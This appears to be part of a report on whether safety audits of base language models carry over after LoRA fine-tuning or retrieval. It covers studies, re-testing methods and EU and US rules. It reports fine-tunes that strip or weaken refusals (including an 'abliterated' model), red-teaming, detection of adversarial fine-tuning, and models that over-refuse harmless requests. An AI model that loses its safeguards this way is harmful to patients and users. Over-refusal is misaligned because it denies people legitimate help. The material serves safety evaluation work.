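Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions that An and colleagues asked without documents, and to 9.2% when five Wikipedia passages were attached to each question. At those rates, the model would have about a 22% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 500 such questions without documents, but with the passages the same weights would be expected to give about 46. A genuine perfect score on the plain model would therefore not rule out many unsafe answers with retrieval.

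The deployed system's rate of harmful compliance is the original model's rate plus any change the adaptation causes. The audit puts a bound only on the original rate. Results from other people's models give some idea of the change, but they vary too widely to be of much use. In the LoRA experiments by Cao and colleagues, the change in average harmful compliance ranged from a 4-point fall to a 58-point rise, depending on the model and the training data.

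### One hundred models, and benchmarks that disagree

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct test of whether audits still hold after fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues observe that developers routinely fine-tune models for particular fields, while safety assessments typically cover only the models before fine-tuning. That practice assumes that fine-tuning preserves safety.

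The study covered 100 models, including both originals and fine-tuned versions. Some were medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use. Others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers compared with the models they came from. The widely used fine-tunes show what institutions actually run, but their training may differ in many ways, so it is easier to attribute a change to fine-tuning in the controlled adaptations.

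Khan and colleagues measured safety with both general benchmarks and ones specific to the field. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes that varied from model to model, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. They conclude that safety is not stable under ordinary adaptation, and that relying on tests of the original model without retesting the fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use it overlooks practical sources of harm.

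This is strong evidence against assuming that an audit carries over, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning usually makes a model less safe. Some of the contradictions may not reflect real changes in behaviour. In the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some of the largest changes came from a judge that misread one-word answers. Either way, the disagreement makes re-testing harder, because a hospital that re-tests its assistant on a single benchmark could get a reassuring result that another benchmark would contradict.

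### Medical models and their originals

Hospitals can download models that others have fine-tuned for medicine, and might expect these to be safer in a clinical setting. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 such models with the general models they were made from.

Each model controlled a robot in a simulated patient room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. It could refuse an instruction or respond with a plan built from 11 skills, such as picking up an object. The researchers used a language model to help write 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. One was to ignore an emergency alarm, and another was to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the reply and the planned actions violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical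 ethics.

Across 14 pairs of original and medically fine-tuned models, fine-tuning brought no significant overall benefit, but individual models changed in both directions. The UltraMedical models did better than their originals, the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did worse, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. A hospital uses a single model, so the lack of a significant overall effect should not reassure it. With only 14 pairs, the study could also have missed a modest average effect.

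The full study covered 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026, with an average violation rate of 54.4%. The median was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open ones. Models refused instructions that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, less often than plainly destructive ones. Whether it is harmful to turn up a patient's oxygen depends on who ordered it and why. General lists of harmful requests contain few cases like this, so a hospital can learn little from a good score on them about how a model will handle such instructions.

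Other clinical failures don't involve refusal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, which included handling contradictory information, resisting emotional pressure and treating demographic groups alike. This is only one pair of models, but an audit of responses to harmful requests would not have measured any of the six, before or after the fine-tuning.

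### Public fine-tunes and their paperwork

An institution that downloads a fine-tuned model depends on the developer's description of it. Han and Takahashi surveyed these descriptions before they designed their repair. They searched Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and picked four originals from which others had made many versions. Those four had about 2,700 tagged derivatives, which a keyword filter cut to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each description covered the model's task, training method, training data and safety.

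The researchers reviewed the best-scoring descriptions by hand and chose a varied set of models to test. Their sample therefore leans towards well-documented models, but some still have no safety note. Anyone who downloads one of those has only the audit of the original model for safety information.

The chosen models were tested on 15 public benchmarks, grouped into four scores from 0 to 100. The table shows how much the scores of each model made from or related to Llama-3.2-1B differ from those of the finished chat model. Negative numbers mean a worse score.

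| Model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-3.2-1B | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
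| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Average | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |

Two models make the averages misleading. One is the pretrained model, which is not an adaptation of the chat model. The other is Aegis-SFT-DPO, which has almost identical losses. Its developer may have started from the pretrained version, or fine-tuning may have undone much of the chat training. Without these two models, the average loss in resisting harmful requests shrinks from 4.9 points to about 1.3, and the average loss on cyber misuse becomes a gain of about 4.3 points.

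The individual rows resemble Khan and colleagues' findings. Six of the eight models got better on at least one score and worse on another. CyberXP_Agent resisted cyber misuse better than the original model but lost nearly 10 points in knowledge and reasoning. A model that knows less may also be less able to help an attacker, so CyberXP_Agent's higher resistance score does not necessarily show more careful judgement.

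The "Abliterated" model in the table scores within 2 points of the original on harmful requests, even though its developer removed its refusals. Either the removal mostly failed or these benchmarks barely detect it. If they barely detect it, the small changes in the other models' scores are weak evidence that those models stayed safe.

On average, four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B resisted harmful requests as well as the original did, but they refused more harmless ones. An institution that repeated only the audit's tests of harmful requests would have missed this problem.

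### How retrieval reorders models

Buyers also use audits to choose between models, and for that purpose only the order matters. An and colleagues ranked their eleven models by safety with and without Wikipedia passages. From safest to least safe, the orders were:

| Place | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama-2-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma-7B |
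| 3 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-70B |
| 4 | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-7B |
| 5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B |
| 6 | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| 7 | Phi-3-Medium | GPT-4o |
| 8 | GPT-4o | Phi-3-Medium |
| 9 | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Mistral-7B v0.2 |
| 10 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Mistral-7B v0.3 |
| 11 | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B |

The models' safety rankings with and without documents are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Gemma moved the most, from sixth without documents to second with them, but it reads documents poorly, so its new rank does not mean it is safe. Excluding Gemma, the correlation is about 0.90. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them.

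That rule works better for the least safe models than for the safest. The three least safe models kept their exact ranks when documents were added. But the four safest gave unsafe answers only 0.3% to 0.5% of the time without documents, so a typical audit could not have distinguished them. With documents, two of these four differed widely: Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 1% unsafe answers and Llama-3-8B gave 9.2%.

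An audit of the plain models would have made Qwen-2.5-7B look safer than Gemma-3-12B, or at least as safe, but in later tests Qwen was less safe than Gemma when the models had documents. In the experiments by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen correctly answered fewer harmful questions than Gemma when neither had documents, but more when both had articles on the topic, whether or not the articles contained the answer. Nawal and colleagues found nearly equal harm scores for the two models without a web page, but a much worse score for Qwen with a page containing arguments against the harmful act.

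An and colleagues also found that red-teaming results mostly did not transfer from the plain model to the same model with retrieval. In red-teaming, testers look for wordings that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

### What does carry over

An audit of the original model still has some value. In An and colleagues' tests, many of the questions that models answered unsafely without documents also got unsafe answers with documents, though retrieval added new failures. In the robot study, size and release date were the main factors in how safe an open model was, while medical fine-tuning made no significant difference on average. The choice of original model may therefore matter more than whether it was adapted. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on maths problems or medical exam questions refused about as often as before.

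A failed audit is therefore more informative than a passed one. A model that passes may or may not stay safe after adaptation, but a model that is unsafe on its own will probably be unsafe with documents too, and there is little reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to fix it. There are exceptions, such as the UltraMedical models and Vikhr-Instruct, but they are not a good reason to choose an unsafe model.

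An institution can use an audit of the original model in three ways. It can reject weak candidates before spending money on adapting them. Its own tests can include the individual requests that the model failed, since old failures tend to persist. And it can use the audit result as a baseline for measuring change, provided it can run the same requests under its own settings.

The audit applies directly in a few situations. For example, when several services share one model on a server, a service that uses no adapter and no retrieved documents runs the audited weights on ordinary requests. If its instructions and numerical precision also match those in the audit, the operator only needs to check that the audit covered the harms relevant to that service.

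Software that compares the original and adapted models can catch some harmful fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the training data and both versions of the model, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. In more than 1,400 audits, it caught 56.2% of deliberate attacks when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless jobs. Subtle, unintended damage from harmless data remained difficult to detect, and this is the kind of damage a hospital's adapter is most likely to have.

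### A re-test with four versions

Retrieval and LoRA can each be on or off, which gives four versions to test. All four should receive the same requests, with the settings that staff will use.

| Version | What its result tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | Whether the developer's result holds under the hospital's own settings |
| Original model, with retrieval | The effect of the documents and the template around them |
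| Adapted model, no documents | The effect of the adapter |
| Adapted model, with retrieval | How the assistant behaves in use |

Tests of the last version determine whether the assistant is fit to use, so a hospital that can test only one version should test that one. Testing the others helps locate the source of a problem. If unsafe answers appear as soon as documents are added, a new adapter is unlikely to fix them, and the hospital should check the template, the documents and who can retrieve them.

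Testing all four also reveals whether the two additions make each other worse. The extra effect of combining them is

both − retrieval only − adapter only + neither

As an invented example, suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests, the model with retrieval to 4%, the model with the adapter to 6%, and the model with both to 15%. The formula gives 15 − 4 − 6 + 1 = 6. Adding the two separate increases to the original 1% would predict only 9%, and the other 6 percentage points come from the combination.

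Using identical requests makes small changes easier to see, because the hospital can count the requests whose label changed. Suppose 14 of 420 labels changed between the original model and the full assistant, 12 from safe to unsafe and 2 the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Nikkumbh and colleagues used this kind of paired test, called McNemar's test.

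The hospital should also keep its safety instructions the same in all four versions and change only what retrieval requires. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the documents with the effect of the new instructions.

### Writing requests about the institution's own harms

General lists are useful for comparison with the developer's audit, but the hospital also needs test requests about its own work. Nakao and Takemoto's method is easy to copy. They adapted their nine categories from a list based on OpenAI's usage policies, and checked that every harmful instruction broke at least one principle of medical ethics. Then they had a language model rewrite each instruction into a harmless version with a similar length and structure. The new version had to ask for something useful, so simply adding "not" wasn't enough. In a hospital's test, a request to alter a patient's record to hide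 a late dose could be paired with a harmless one asking how to record a late dose correctly.

Such pairs show whether a model responds to the harm or only to alarming words. A model that refuses both requests is over-refusing, and one that answers both has failed to refuse the harmful one. Staff may have to write some of the harmful requests themselves. GPT-4.1 repeatedly refused to write instructions for three of the nine categories, so the researchers had to use a smaller model.

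For some requests, the corpus should contain the harmful answer, so that the assistant cannot pass merely by having nothing to report.

The requests should also cover every language that staff and patients use. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained their adapters in English, Korean and Chinese, then tested them in six other languages. The share of flagged answers rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese. Human labels did not cover those three languages, so the sizes of these increases are uncertain.

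### When to repeat the test

A hospital will keep changing its assistant after the first re-test. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programming assistants, which developers typically certify once, at release, while the organisations that use them keep adding adapters, instructions and tool permissions. Not every change requires testing all four versions.

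| Change | Versions to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New original model, or different numerical precision | All four | Every version depends on those weights |
| New or retrained adapter, even with the same data | The two with the adapter | Training runs that differ only in random seed can differ in safety |
| Adapter merged, combined with another or set to a different strength | The two with the adapter | The resulting weights are new |
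| New kind of document, search method or number of passages | The two with retrieval | The model reads different text |
| New standing instructions | All four | They are part of every input |
| New language, task or group of users | All four, with new requests | The old requests may miss the new harms |

Changing an adapter's strength needs no training, so it is easy to overlook. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied their adapters at a quarter of full strength, the share of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Some of that rise may come from the judge, because the rise was no longer detectable after they subtracted the change on harmless requests.

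Adding one revised guideline hardly justifies a full re-test. A reasonable compromise is to run a short, fixed list of requests after each routine update and the full test after any change listed in the table.

An assistant can get better at its job while giving more flagged answers, so a drop in its performance would not work as a trigger for a new audit. Nikkumbh and colleagues also trained Tiny Aya to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its summaries then matched the reference summaries much better, partly because they were now the right length. But the share of flagged Korean answers rose by 4.5 points, which staff who used the model for summaries would not have noticed.

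## Who must re-test an adapted model

Usually, a developer releases the original model, a software vendor may build it into a product, and an institution deploys it with its own documents or adapter. The EU and the US have different rules on which of these parties must test the adapted model, and many of those rules do not yet apply to language models or are not binding.

### The EU's compute threshold

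The EU's AI Act places some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on providers of AI systems built from them. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model or system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. An institution that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could therefore count as the provider of a new one. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when this happens.

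According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's legal obligations only in exceptional circumstances, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a slightly looser test, based on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to do so.

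Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens used about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

calculations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each involves 800,000 tokens and takes at most

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁵) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁶

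calculations. LoRA needs somewhat fewer, because it computes no updates for the frozen weights. The threshold is about six million times higher, and an institution would need some 10 billion such examples to reach it. Yet LoRA runs on 1,600 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 0.7% to about 47% in one of the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The threshold is a way to identify new models, and it gives no warning of weakened refusals.

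If an institution cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, its threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Even the lower threshold is about 870,000 times the compute in the example. An institution that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its own modification, not for the whole model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

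Purely internal use can also be exempt from the duties for model providers if the process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and if the model poses no systemic risk. A hospital could find it hard to show that an assistant its nurses rely on is not essential to patient care. It would not need the exemption if it had trained only a small adapter.

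### Duties for high-risk uses

The AI Act sets much heavier duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or judging who should get credit, or because it is a regulated product, like some medical software, or part of one. The provider must manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and make sure the system is accurate and robust. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements.

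*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two main ways an institution can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose or make a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. A bank therefore takes on the provider's duties if it turns a general chat assistant into a tool for assessing loan applicants, even if it changes no weights. Fine-tuning the same model to draft internal emails does not bring those duties, even if the training makes the model stop refusing harmful requests.

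A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, providers don't have to repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

Most of the cases in the table come from Schnurr, who uses them to show how unclear the boundary is.

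| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A retailer extends a vendor's tool for ranking job applicants to its own staff, using their performance reviews, and adds video analysis | Substantial modification, so the retailer becomes the provider |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Not substantial if the original assessment planned for it; otherwise unclear |
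| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |
| A company builds a tool on a general chat system to filter job applicants | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise applicants' CVs | Unclear |

The legal definition does not mention retrieval. Schnurr proposes that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning on different data, connecting additional data sources, revising the system's instructions and replacing its filters. Such a list would cover both retrieval and LoRA, but a change on it would still have to meet the legal definition. Connecting a high-risk system to a new collection of documents would probably be substantial if nobody had assessed the system with such documents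 and they affected its accuracy. Adding a revised guideline to a collection that the assessment already covered probably would not be.

Vendors can influence who has to re-test. If a vendor's first assessment covers a wide range of documents and planned updates, its customers can make those changes without a new one. A narrow assessment costs the vendor less but leaves more of the testing to customers.

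Problems can also arise in a system that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise alarms on the ward, with thresholds based on the first system's estimates. The first system's vendor improves its model as planned, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, and it may perform worse. A hospital that passes retrieved text from one model to another could have the same problem.

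Schnurr wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that the rules do not discourage institutions from improving their systems. He suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reassessments to keep many small changes from adding up unnoticed. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, though he writes in a personal capacity. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification.

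None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The law also clarified a grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system loses this grace period if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply, so a new adapter could bring an older system under them.

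### Banks in the United States

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the statistical models they use, but the current guidance leaves out language models. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new version excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

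Seven months later the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI, introduced by a recent executive order. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative models and for agents, which can act on their own. It suggests that examiners judge a system more by the possible consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. By that standard, a small adapter on a lending assistant would deserve more attention than a large one on a tool for drafting memos.

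Under the OCC's supervisory framework, a bank "may" assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). This comes close to recommending a re-test, since a new adapter or document collection could well be a material change. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, so an examiner can ask about a re-test but cannot use the framework to demand one.

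A bank is answerable under existing fair-lending law if its adapted assistant justifies loan decisions by religion or sex, as the credit-risk assistant described earlier did, whether or not the bank tested the adapter. This liability gives the bank a stronger reason to test than the framework does.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own guide for examiners in September 2026. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes the guide as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

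### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes, though it covers only software that counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device, and how it will test them, when it first applies for authorisation. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

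Such a plan suits an adapter that a manufacturer retrains regularly on the same kind of data, because the FDA can review the tests in advance. In practice, the system has hardly been applied to language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device with generative AI. In March 2026 the agency gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation. An assistant that only helps staff find hospital procedures may not be a medical device, in which case these rules would not apply.

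### What developers offer and require

A developer can check an adapted model if the fine-tuning takes place on its own servers. It can then inspect the training data, test the result and add safety measures, as Fraser and colleagues suspected OpenAI of doing. A developer that publishes its weights can attach conditions to the download, but it does not see the institution's data or the finished adapter.

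OpenAI is now closing its self-service fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there cannot start.
- Since 2 July, neither can those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to train new ones.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Microsoft has continued to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers, but both models date from 2024. Institutions that want to fine-tune a newer model may increasingly turn to downloadable ones, and they would have to do all the testing themselves.

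Hosted models also change when the institutions using them don't want them to. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to retire on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A hospital that had connected its guidelines to the older version would need to repeat all its tests on the new one. Customers have used OpenAI's Evals platform to run such tests, but OpenAI scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026 and directs them to another tool, Promptfoo.

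In the EU, when an institution turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the system's original provider normally has to supply the information and technical access needed for the new assessment. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems have a separate duty with no such exemption, and Schnurr finds it unclear which rule prevails.

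Prohibiting high-risk uses in the terms of use may not be enough to keep them out of a system's intended purpose. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on high-risk systems (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Under the draft, such a prohibition does not count if the provider's marketing promotes those uses (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). For example, a developer that advertises its assistant to recruiters could not rely on terms that forbid using it for recruitment.

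### The dispute over who should re-test

The main argument for making the hospital re-test the model is that only the hospital has the complete system, including its guidelines, adapter, instructions and settings. The developer of a downloadable model may not know that the hospital uses it, and Schnurr doubts that even companies that host their models can monitor everything their customers build. The hospital also decides what to change and knows which mistakes would hurt its patients.

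However, many institutions could not re-test an adapted model well. A small clinic lacks the staff and expertise for a sound comparison, and might meet a legal testing requirement by running one general benchmark and filing the result. Thousands of institutions would also repeat much of the same work.

Developers could do some of that work once for everyone. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its model on several standard harmless datasets, test it with ordinary documents in the context, and publish the results. Some models lose their refusals much more easily than others after the same training, and buyers could use the results to avoid those models. Developers would then have a reason to make refusals last.

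The best reply is that no such test can cover the hospital's own adapter, because the damage varies with the training data and even with the random seed. Making developers liable for every adaptation would also give them a reason to forbid fine-tuning or stop publishing weights. That would most hurt hospitals that must keep patient data on site.

Both arguments are sound, but they support different tests. The developer should measure how well a model withstands typical adaptation, and the institution must test the system it will use. A vendor that sells the same adapter and retrieval software to many hospitals could do most of the institution's testing, leaving each hospital to test with its own documents.

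The EU's rules for high-risk systems divide the work similarly, with the new provider carrying out the assessment and the original provider required to help. A staff assistant that only looks up hospital procedures probably falls outside those rules, so a hospital that wants a developer's or vendor's test results would have to ask for them in the purchase contract. It could also ask for enough notice of any change to the model to repeat its own tests before the change reaches staff.
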